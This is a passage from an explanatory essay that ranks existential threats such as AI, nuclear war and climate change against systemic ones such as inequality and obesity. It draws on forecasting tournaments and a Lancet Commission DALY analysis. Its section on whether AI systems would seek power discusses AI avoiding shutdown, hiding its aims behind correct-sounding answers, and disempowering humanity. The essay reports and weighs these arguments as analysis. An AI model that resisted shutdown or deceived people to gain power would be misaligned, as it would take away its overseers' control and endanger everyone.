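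Some of the disagreement was about timing. The superforecasters who replied to a survey after the tournament had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, but raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. On the same assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 3% and the experts put it at 7%. The experts' estimate was then about twice the superforecasters', compared with nine times for extinction by 2100 without the assumption.

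The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt to find the source of the disagreement. The institute brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some very sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at about 20% and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%, and both groups barely changed their estimates. Even the most informative question they could find that would be answered by 2030 was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

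But the sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the groups strongly disagreed about when AI would become dangerous. Such a sceptic would still want AI safety research, but might reasonably spend more on poverty first.

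### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the predictions. Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
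| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters here, but worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts seem to have expected fast progress in general, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen.

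Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of any existential risk.

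AI has continued to surprise forecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions were among the most accurate.

This is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate somewhat, since they thought extinction more likely if powerful AI arrived early. It is much weaker evidence on whether such AI would kill everyone, the question on which they and the experts disagree most.

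### The odds people give now

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from May and June 2026. It covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, so its figures aren't odds of extinction. The median expert sees a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if by that year it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. With rapid progress, experts attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with 30% if progress is slow.

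The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts gave a 5% chance of disaster without any assumption about progress. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for the same kind of disaster. The institute recruited a different group of people for the later forecast, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have grown less worried.

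The same post introduces forecasts by AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the panel's figure. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test in July. But that test uses ordinary forecasting questions, and Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to unusual ones. The models have probably also read many of the human forecasts, so their answers aren't independent evidence.

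Some people who build AI give much higher odds. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that he meant within the next ten years. The institute's panel gave a 2% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, so Hubinger's estimate is at least five times higher, for a far worse event over a shorter period. The institute also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated a 25% chance of extinction within the next few decades.

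People inside AI companies know the newest systems best, and Todd's review suggests that their leaders have predicted progress well. But nobody scores their estimates of extinction risk for accuracy, and journalists are far more likely to report a researcher who puts the risk at 10% than one who puts it at 0.1%. The published estimates show that some people inside the companies are seriously concerned, but not how common that concern is.

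### What the numbers can't tell us

Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether they were right, but nobody will get that kind of feedback on extinction. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a few months before the tournament, that ordinary forecasting tournaments were badly suited to questions about extinction.

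Reciprocal scoring is a clever substitute, but it rewards people for knowing what others think. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088%, and the best-scoring AI experts put it at 0.24%. There were only five such experts, which weakens the case for trusting low estimates. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another, perhaps only because they had spent a lot of time talking together.

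The experts weren't a random sample either. They volunteered for months of work on existential risk, and the institute recruited partly through blogs and Twitter. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already feared extinction were probably more likely to sign up. Good forecasters don't always give low estimates, though. Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

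The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. The institute asked a group of American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It later showed people from the same group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

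People used to thinking about probability would likely change their answers much less, but the institute didn't test its experts this way. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Experienced researchers can also misread the answers. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an error involving a question that asked people to predict other people's judgements. The institute revised its report because of the error.

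If a question's wording inflates every estimate tenfold, AI will still rank above asteroids, but comparisons with deaths from malaria or poverty will be wrong because researchers measure those directly.

### Would AI systems seek power?

Many high estimates depend on the argument that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power, and eventually take it from humanity permanently. They might seek it because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and more control over people, and because a system can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off.

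In his 2026 paper, Thorstad objects that this argument conflates several claims. Power may be useful for most goals, but an agent usually has more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad get many things he wants, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the argument to work, AI systems must want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

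People who expect AI to cause human extinction often point out how hard it is to give a system the right goals. Researchers once rewarded a simple agent for keeping down the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model. It refused, because its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. He concludes that capable systems won't misunderstand us in such crude ways. He accepts that they may well have slightly wrong goals, but argues that a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea, for example, would hardly threaten humanity.

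He also examines a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and treat shutdown as a state it can never leave. Suppose the agent could settle in any of five states, one of which is shutdown. If we shuffle the rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest reward only one time in five, so for most sets of rewards the agent does better by staying on.

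Thorstad replies with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents will go there and stay. Either adding Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting possible rewards is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Training doesn't shuffle rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. Even if the theorem did predict that AI systems would avoid shutdown, that wouldn't show that they would disempower humanity.

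Thorstad's conclusion affects the whole ranking because longtermists usually name AI as the largest existential risk this century. If the risk is lower than they think, work on poverty, global health and climate change becomes relatively more attractive. Lifland estimated that saving a present life costs about $375 through work on AI and $4,500 through the best health charities. If AI risk is a tenth of what he assumed, and the same spending still removes the same share of it, the AI figure rises to $3,750, close to that of the charities. At a thirtieth of the risk, it rises to $11,250, two and a half times the charities' figure.

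A defender of the higher estimates should probably concede that nobody has proved that most intelligent agents would seek catastrophic power, but argue that the danger doesn't depend on this. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems seek such power, and companies may deploy a great many systems. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the right thing to say. A system that wanted power would have good reason to give the same answer, as Thorstad himself notes in discussing deception. Grey and Segerie argue that current systems already show early examples of misaligned behaviour. People could also use AI to make a biological weapon, whatever the system wanted.

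This reply shows only that a catastrophe is possible. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks Thorstad has shown the risk to be negligible, but he doesn't claim that. He is right that the existing examples are far milder than an attempt to disempower humanity, and the inference from one to the other needs more support than it has. His paper is a good reason to distrust estimates of 10% or more that rest mainly on the power-seeking argument, and a weaker reason to doubt the superforecasters' 0.38%.

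### Which parts of the order hold up

Ord, the superforecasters and the experts all rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of human extinction or existential catastrophe. Both groups in the tournament rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%. Ord's estimate for AI was a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. Natural threats rank at or near the bottom of every list that includes them.

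Forecasters disagree much more about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the greater threat. Ord considers engineered pandemics 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters considered nuclear war seven times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. The tournament is a weak test of this ranking because the institute left engineered pathogens out of the main debate and asked about them only in a single survey afterwards. It did so because the tournament's funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas.

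AI's lead also depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. The superforecasters ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, nearly twice as likely as AI.

The tournament's published comparison of threats leaves out climate change, so the results can't support or refute Ord's claim that AI is a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. The participants also weren't asked to divide money between AI and poverty. How to divide it depends on the absolute size of the risk, which the groups disagree about most. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance to 240 million.

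## Putting all threats on one scale of lost healthy life

In October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health estimated how much healthy life people could lose by 2100 to each of 17 threats, including nuclear war, malicious AI, climate change and inequality. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had estimated the odds of disasters, so they never had to weigh AI against inequality or obesity. The commission's work is probably the most direct published comparison of existential threats with systemic problems.

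The Commission's co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre that estimates how much ill health each disease causes worldwide. When the project began, IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections among the threats to examine. AI and inequality were added later. The Commission presented its results at a session in Berlin. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* advertises the session as a new framework for setting priorities.

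### Healthy years that policy could save

The Commission uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as two.

For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst one for 2025 to 2100. The difference between them is the "amenable" loss, the part that policy could still prevent. If smoking caused 5 billion DALYs in the worst future and 2 billion in the best, for example, its score would be 3 billion. According to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026), the analysis covered 204 countries and territories. The Commission started with hundreds of possible threats and kept those that governments,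 funders and companies could realistically act on.

Nuclear war and an AI catastrophe may never happen, so the Commission also took their probability into account. These are the six scores that matter most here:

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billions of DALYs) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 | Excess weight, poor diet and lack of exercise |
| Low education | 16.1 | Includes health gains from slower population growth |
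| Income inequality | 13.8 | Ill health linked to unequal incomes |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 | Weighted by probability |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | Weighted by probability; about 133 million deaths |
| Climate change | 1.89 | Warming of 4.4°C instead of 1.8°C; direct, measurable harms only |

Covid-19 caused about half a billion DALYs, so the score for obesity equals about 46 such pandemics. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, gives 246 billion DALYs as the Commission's baseline forecast for all disease and injury over the period. He also warns against adding the scores together. The researchers calculated each one separately, so if a person left school early, earns little and becomes obese, the same lost year of health could be counted under all three headings.

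The scores also differ in how much evidence supports them. IHME has decades of data on weight and illness. Inequality is harder to score, because people in unequal countries may be less healthy for other reasons, such as poor public hospitals. There is no record of deaths from AI on which to base a score.

The scoring may also favour the familiar threats. Suppose obesity would cause 30 billion DALYs in the worst future, 7 billion in the best and 15 billion if present trends continued. Its score would be the gap between the worst and best futures, 23 billion, but a policy that achieved the best future would probably prevent only 8 billion. The scores for AI and nuclear war seem less affected by this problem, since the Commission has already reduced them to reflect how unlikely those disasters are.

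Climate change scores lowest of the six, partly because the Commission could measure only some of its harms. It counted harms such as extreme heat and air pollution, but left out displacement, drought and effects on mental health, so the true burden is probably higher, Europa Press reports. The estimate would have to be more than seven times as high to match the one for inequality. Adding a few missing diseases would not close that gap, but it might close if warming made wars or famines much more common.

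A worldwide total also doesn't show who loses the healthy years. Women and children in sub-Saharan Africa have the most to gain from better education, and the region would bear about 70% of the avoidable burden if international health aid collapsed. Someone who thinks, as Crary does, that injustice is wrong in itself would give these losses extra weight, which a sum of DALYs can't include.

### The pyramid

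The Commission arranged the threats in a pyramid instead of simply listing them in order of DALYs. It put malicious AI and nuclear conflict at the top because of their "extinction potential". Inequality has a higher score than either but is in the tier below, along with obesity, low education, climate change and 11 others, including air pollution, smoking, natural pandemics and conventional war.

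The top of the pyramid ranks threats by severity, while the DALY scores come closer to expected harm. A finance minister who saw only the pyramid might think that AI will probably harm people's health more than inequality will, while one who saw only the scores might think human extinction is a moderate health problem. Even people close to the project seem to have found the scores unexpected. Before the launch, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, described education, inequality and obesity as ranking "surprisingly high" and malicious AI as a "wildcard".

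Extinction could still be ranked first for two reasons that the DALY score doesn't capture. It would prevent every later generation from living, which DALYs up to 2100 leave out. Someone could also be more averse to a small chance of losing everyone than to a certain loss of the same expected size. Both are moral judgements that health data can't settle. The number of people extinction would kill isn't an additional reason, because the DALY score already includes them. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the Commission describes both dangers as combining "a potentially immense consequence" with a probability far below one, but an expected value already takes account of consequence and probability.

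The Commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes, which could in theory cause extinction, because they are so unlikely this century. It excluded mirror life because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to estimate the harm. That is understandable in a ranking that needs a number for each threat, but the Commission scored AI even though nobody has built an AI system able to kill everyone either. Mirror life's absence from the list is therefore no evidence that it is less dangerous than the threats that were included, such as alcohol.

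The label "malicious AI" also covers several different threats. Cribb lists routes to disaster from the Commission's report, including people using AI to design new diseases or wreck financial systems. Another route is loss of control over a system that pursues its own goals, which need not involve malice by anyone. Ord lists engineered pandemics separately. If the Commission had scored AI-designed diseases separately from loss of control, each would have ranked lower than the two do together. Grouping also raises obesity's rank, since its score includes poor diet and lack of exercise.

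### How much the AI score depends on the odds

The Commission relied on expert opinion and the 2022 tournament to estimate the odds of an AI disaster. According to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), the Commission's report gives two probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists. The second is 7.5 times the first, so the choice between them could move AI far up or down the list.

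As an illustration, suppose that the score rises and falls in proportion to the chance of extinction:

- If the 10.4 billion rests on the specialists' 3%, the superforecasters' odds would give 10.4 ÷ 7.5 = about 1.4 billion, which is below climate change.
- If it rests on the superforecasters' 0.4%, the specialists' odds would give 10.4 × 7.5 = 78 billion, more than three times the score for obesity.

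A rough calculation can narrow this range. The Commission's figures for nuclear conflict work out to about 70 DALYs per death. The calculation assumes the same ratio for AI and a population of 9 billion when disaster strikes, slightly below the peak of 9.5 billion that the Commission forecasts for 2064. Catastrophes that most people survive also add to the total.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
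|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Chance of any AI catastrophe, including extinction | 2.13% | 12% |
| Expected loss if the survivable catastrophes kill only a tenth of humanity | 3.5 billion DALYs | 25 billion |
| Expected loss if every catastrophe kills everyone | 13 billion DALYs | 76 billion |

The published score of 10.4 billion falls within the superforecasters' range. It would also fit the experts' odds, but only if policy could prevent less than half of the danger. So the score is probably closer to the superforecasters' view, though this calculation is too crude for us to be sure.

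The ranking depends heavily on whose odds one believes. On the superforecasters' odds, AI scores no higher than inequality, even if every catastrophe kills everyone. On the experts' odds, it scores higher than obesity, provided that policy could prevent nearly all of the danger. Hubinger's 10% for the next decade alone would put AI first by a wide margin. More data on obesity or inequality would not settle the ranking, because nearly all the uncertainty is about AI. The tournament's odds also predate four years of unexpectedly fast progress in AI.

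The score for nuclear conflict depends less on the chance of extinction. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, or about 7 million expected deaths in a population of 9 billion. The nuclear experts gave it 0.55%, or about 50 million. The Commission's figure is 133 million, so by either group's estimate, most of the expected deaths must come from wars that humanity survives. Someone who thinks nuclear war could never kill everyone can therefore still accept most of the score.

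Forecasters of nuclear war also have some history to go on. Cribb quotes the Commission's count of 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, about one incident every 18 months. None of them led to a nuclear war, and how near each came is a matter of judgement, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable record. The Commission also expects conventional wars to kill 81 million people by 2100, fewer than its expected toll from nuclear war, even though conventional wars are certain to continue and a nuclear war may never come.

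### People who are never born

DALYs measure losses to people who exist. If humanity died out in 2060, the count would include the years lost by everyone then alive, but none for the people who would otherwise have been born in 2061. A simple count of disease would fall to zero, because nobody would be alive to fall ill.

The same feature affects the score for education. Dockrill explains that better schooling would reduce the burden of disease partly by making people healthier and partly by slowing population growth. Better health is plainly a benefit, but slower population growth lowers the total mainly because people who are never born can't get sick. Bostrom counts a life that never begins as a loss, so he would call that part of the score a harm. Someone with a person-affecting view wouldn't count it as a benefit either, since not existing is no better for anybody than being ill. Smaller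 families may help mothers and children, but that is a gain in health and belongs with the first part. Education's real score may therefore be lower than 16.1 billion on both views.

A longtermist would object much more strongly to the end date. Suppose the population averages 9 billion between 2025 and 2100. People will then live a total of 675 billion years, and the Commission's scores are equal to these shares of them:

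| Threat | Avoidable loss per year (DALYs) | Share of all years lived |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 308 million | 3.4% |
| Low education | 215 million | 2.4% |
| Income inequality | 184 million | 2.0% |
| Climate change | 25 million | 0.3% |

If inequality went on taking 2% of healthy life for as long as humanity existed, the expected loss would be about the same as from a 2% chance of extinction. A longer future wouldn't change this, because both losses would grow in proportion. Permanent inequality would then be a larger problem than AI by the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate of AI extinction risk, but a smaller one by the experts' 3% estimate.

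Most people who put extinction first expect inequality to end, or at least to shrink. If it continues at the same rate until 2200 and then disappears, the total loss from 2025 is about 32 billion DALYs. A 0.4% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 36 million years of life for every year that humanity would otherwise have survived. The total expected loss from extinction is therefore larger than the loss from inequality if humanity would have lasted more than about 900 more years. If humanity would have lasted a million years, it is over a thousand times as large.

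Thorstad's objection also applies here. If the risk of extinction from all causes stays at 20% per century, humanity's expected future is only about four centuries, and a 0.4% chance of losing it is an expected loss of about 14 billion years of life. That is less than half the 32 billion lost to inequality. So extending the Commission's measure past 2100 ranks extinction first only if inequality is temporary and humanity later becomes fairly safe.

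Climate change also ranks higher if losses after 2100 count. Europa Press reports that without drastic cuts in emissions, the harm will keep accumulating after that date and will make other threats worse. At the century's average rate of 25 million DALYs a year, climate change would take almost 1,300 years to equal the 32 billion from inequality. But the rate in 2100 will probably be well above that average. If it were four times as high and stayed there, climate change would reach 32 billion around 2400. Cribb writes that climate change is a real extinction risk in later centuries, so a commission that looked as far as 2300 might have had to consider it for the top tier of the pyramid.

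### Rankings that ask a different question

Other institutions have produced different lists, often because they began with a different question. RAND (2024), a report from an American policy institute, assessed global catastrophic risk for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It left out inequality and obesity because the government had asked only about catastrophes.

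The researchers found that overall catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably increase further over the next decade, but they expected the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same. These trends can help an emergency agency see where its plans are going out of date. But a fast-growing risk can still be small, so ranking threats by trend could give a very different order from ranking them by expected deaths.

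The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five threats. According to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025), they include climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI in military decisions. Biodiversity loss is on neither RAND's list nor the Lancet Commission's. Scientists who study the Earth's climate and ecosystems helped write the report, which treats damage to these systems as a catastrophe in its own right. The Lancet Commission counts such damage only to the extent that it makes people ill or kills them.

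The World Economic Forum, which organises the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, ranks risks by surveying people in business, government and universities about how severe they expect each risk to be. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) quotes a separate *Lancet* commission, which notes that both the Forum and the UN have ranked misinformation above extreme weather and armed conflict as a short-term threat. Misinformation isn't among the 17 threats to health.

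The short horizon explains much of the contrast. Suppose someone agrees with the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and spreads it evenly over the 75 years. Their chance for the next two years is then 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250, while misinformation is already widespread. They could rank misinformation first in a survey about the next two years and AI first in one about the century without contradicting themselves.

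The results of a survey of leaders also depend on who answers. People tend to name whatever has been in the news, and they may mean different things by "severe", whereas the Lancet Commission uses a unit with a fixed meaning. But a survey can include harms that nobody knows how to convert into years of healthy life, such as the loss of trust in elections.

These rankings leave out cost, so they don't show where a funder's next dollar would do the most good. The Lancet Commission comes closest because it counts only losses that policy could prevent, but it doesn't show what preventing them would cost. Obesity scores 2.2 times as high as AI, but a dollar spent on reducing AI risk would save more healthy life if it cut AI's score by more than 2.2 times the percentage that a dollar spent on obesity would cut obesity's.

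## Whether inequality and climate change raise existential risk

The *Lancet* Commission scored inequality, climate change and AI separately, although each can make the others worse. Some critics argue that existential threats are inseparable from systemic problems, because inequality and climate change may produce the wars, failed governments and badly controlled technology that could end humanity. Such connections probably exist, but they change the ranking only if they account for a lot of risk and someone can remove that risk at a reasonable price.

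### How to measure a risk factor

EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* contrasts risk factors, such as great-power war, with existential security factors, which lower the chance of catastrophe. Trust between governments might be a security factor.

Ord measures a factor by comparing two probabilities:

contribution of a factor = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk with the factor at its best achievable level

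On his figures, total risk over the next century would fall from 16.7% to about 15% if peace between the great powers were certain, so great-power war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. 80,000 Hours gives his figure as "more than a percentage point". Either figure is over 100 times his estimate for all natural threats together.

The 1.7 points cannot be added to the risk from AI and engineered pandemics, because the same catastrophe can count under more than one factor. If a war led a country to release an engineered virus, for example, the catastrophe would count under both war and pandemics. The contributions of several factors can therefore add up to more than the total risk.

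Ord also reached his figure by asking how much risk would vanish if you knew that the great powers would stay at peace. But lasting peace would be evidence that this century's leaders were sensible, which is a reason for optimism about AI too. Preventing war without changing anything else would therefore probably remove less risk than he estimates.

Defining a factor broadly also makes it look more important. "Human carelessness", for example, might account for nearly all existential risk, but knowing that doesn't help a funder decide what to pay for.

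### From unequal incomes to catastrophe

Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue in detail that inequality is a risk factor. They consider income inequality within rich countries, after taxes and benefits, so their conclusions don't automatically apply to the gap between rich and poor countries, which many critics of longtermism care about more. They say they argue the long-term part of their case "somewhat speculatively", and the evidence varies a lot from one step of the argument to the next.

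Schmidt and Juijn first argue that inequality could weaken the institutions that protect against existential risks. Markets tend to undersupply protection against rare disasters, so governments have to prepare for pandemics, regulate dangerous research and negotiate treaties. Schmidt and Juijn compare good institutions to a strong immune system, which helps even against germs that nobody has identified yet. Inequality may let rich people and powerful industries bend laws to suit themselves, which political scientists call elite capture. It may also make citizens trust one another less and become less willing to pay for things that benefit everyone.

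The most relevant evidence for this link comes from a 2005 study of natural disasters by the economist Matthew Kahn. After allowing for national income, he found significantly lower death rates in more equal countries. The study is more useful because it looked at deaths rather than opinions. But governments have long experience of floods and earthquakes, and a country that handles them well might still fail to control a new technology. Kahn also found that richer countries suffer far fewer deaths, so reducing inequality by making a country much poorer could cancel the benefit.

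One might object that a far-sighted elite would protect the future better than ordinary voters do. Rich donors already pay for much of the research on existential risk, and rich people may be more patient. Schmidt and Juijn reply that a modest cut in income inequality would leave plenty of large donors. They add that lobbyists usually pursue short-term opportunities, and that the best-organised industries include oil, gas and weapons. A society that gave up democratic checks in the hope of wise rulers might also be unable to restore them if the rulers turned out badly. This is a good answer if the redistribution is modest, which is all they propose.

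Inequality may also lead to conflict by dividing people politically. In the US House of Representatives, the correlation between polarisation and income inequality reaches 0.95 in some periods, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two things that rise steadily over the same decades will be highly correlated. Schmidt and Juijn accept that polarisation may cause inequality, or that something else may cause both.

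The argument then moves from polarisation to war. Its proponents cite research linking polarisation to violent conflict within and between countries, and a preliminary analysis in which more unequal American states were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, after allowing for income, race and education. They regard populist leaders as less cooperative and more willing to take risks abroad. Conflicts and arms races make the deliberate use of nuclear or biological weapons more likely, and accidents too. The Cold War's several nuclear close calls are good evidence that arms races are dangerous, but there is little evidence that income inequality starts them.

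Inequality may also raise existential risk by weakening cooperation. More equal societies give more foreign aid and score better on the Global Peace Index. Perhaps people who support one another at home find it easier to care about foreigners and future generations. But causation may run the other way, since a public that already values solidarity may vote for both high taxes and generous aid.

The link to technology policy has the least evidence. Schmidt and Juijn want institutions and protective knowledge to advance faster than dangerous inventions, an idea called differential progress. They suggest that more equal countries might manage this better, because their governments may fund research that markets neglect and because a good safety net makes it easier to study subjects that don't pay well. They offer these last suggestions only as ideas for further research.

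Schmidt and Juijn also note that reducing inequality could raise existential risk if it speeds up economic growth. In an OECD study by Federico Cingano, a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 100, was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth per year. Other studies published between 1994 and 2014 were about evenly divided on whether inequality helps or harms growth. If greater equality does speed up growth, it could bring dangerous technology sooner, but it could also reduce existential risk by paying for vaccines and safety research. Schmidt and Juijn can't tell which effect is larger.

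They conclude that longtermists should favour less inequality, because several mechanisms point that way and only one is uncertain. That is a reasonable guess about the direction of the effect, but counting mechanisms doesn't show how large it is. Inequality leads to catastrophe through polarisation and war only if every step holds. If there were four steps and each had a 50% chance of holding, the whole route would have a chance of about 6%. Several routes raise the total probability, but by less than it seems, because many of them depend on the same early steps.

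The short-term case against inequality is much stronger. Studies find that doubling a household's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, whether the household is rich or poor. An extra $10,000 for a family that earns $10,000 therefore does as much good as an extra $80,000 for a family that earns $80,000. Anyone who accepts this has a good reason to reduce inequality, whether or not it raises the risk of extinction.

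### Could climate change end humanity?

Inequality also affects climate change. Recent studies find that rich countries with more inequality have higher carbon emissions, perhaps because people there work longer hours and compete through what they buy. In poor countries, emissions are higher where there is less inequality, since a family that escapes poverty may buy its first car.

Climate change can also do enormous damage directly. Kemp and colleagues give four reasons to fear a global catastrophe:

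- Changes in climate played a part in the fall of many earlier societies and in all five of the great mass extinctions. People are now adding carbon to the atmosphere at a speed without precedent in the geological record.
- Warming could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Food shortages, lost land and economic damage could combine until systems fail in many countries at once.
- A damaged climate could prevent humanity from recovering from something else, such as a nuclear war.

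The last reason matters most for existential risk, because humanity's failure to recover would turn a terrible century into an existential catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues call this a latent risk, meaning one that stays dormant until times are bad.

Kemp and colleagues give some alarming figures. In a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million now. For the top four maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than a tenth of production rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has an 18% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 4.5°C. These figures are reasons to fear famine and mass migration, but Kemp and colleagues don't estimate the chance of extinction.

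Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021), in *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, examined how well researchers had documented the route from warming to collapse. They reviewed about 3,000 publications and found 41 studies with data from 1990 onwards that connected climate change and food shortages with starvation, deaths in conflict or emigration. They drew a diagram of each study and merged the diagrams into one, reducing about 950 variables to 39 and about 1,150 links to 105. The merged diagram contains about 32,000 feedback loops. In one, bad weather cuts food production, hunger leads to conflict, and the conflict makes food scarcer.

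The diagram is a good guide to where the evidence is. Twenty of the studies concern conflict, twelve concern emigration and only nine concern starvation. But a thick line means that many studies examined a link, not that the effect is large. When studies disagreed about a link, the team chose the direction that most of them supported. None of the 41 studies covers the link that matters most here, from hunger, conflict or migration to the actual collapse of a society, because no modern society has collapsed in the sense that historians use the word.

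The contrary view is that even severe warming would almost certainly leave survivors, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 reflects this. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that scientists should study collapse and extinction. But they argue that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the wider public debate already give too much attention to catastrophic scenarios such as RCP8.5, the IPCC's highest emissions pathway. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, answered that such risks are "neglected, plausible, and safe to study".

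Both sides can be partly right, because a scientist can use an extreme emissions pathway without studying what would happen to governments and food supplies. Kemp and colleagues' evidence of neglect is mostly about those effects. Only 189 of the 2,143 papers in a review on climate and health discussed extreme effects or wider failures such as famine and war. Peñuelas and Nogué repeated the call for research on collapse in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies* (2023).

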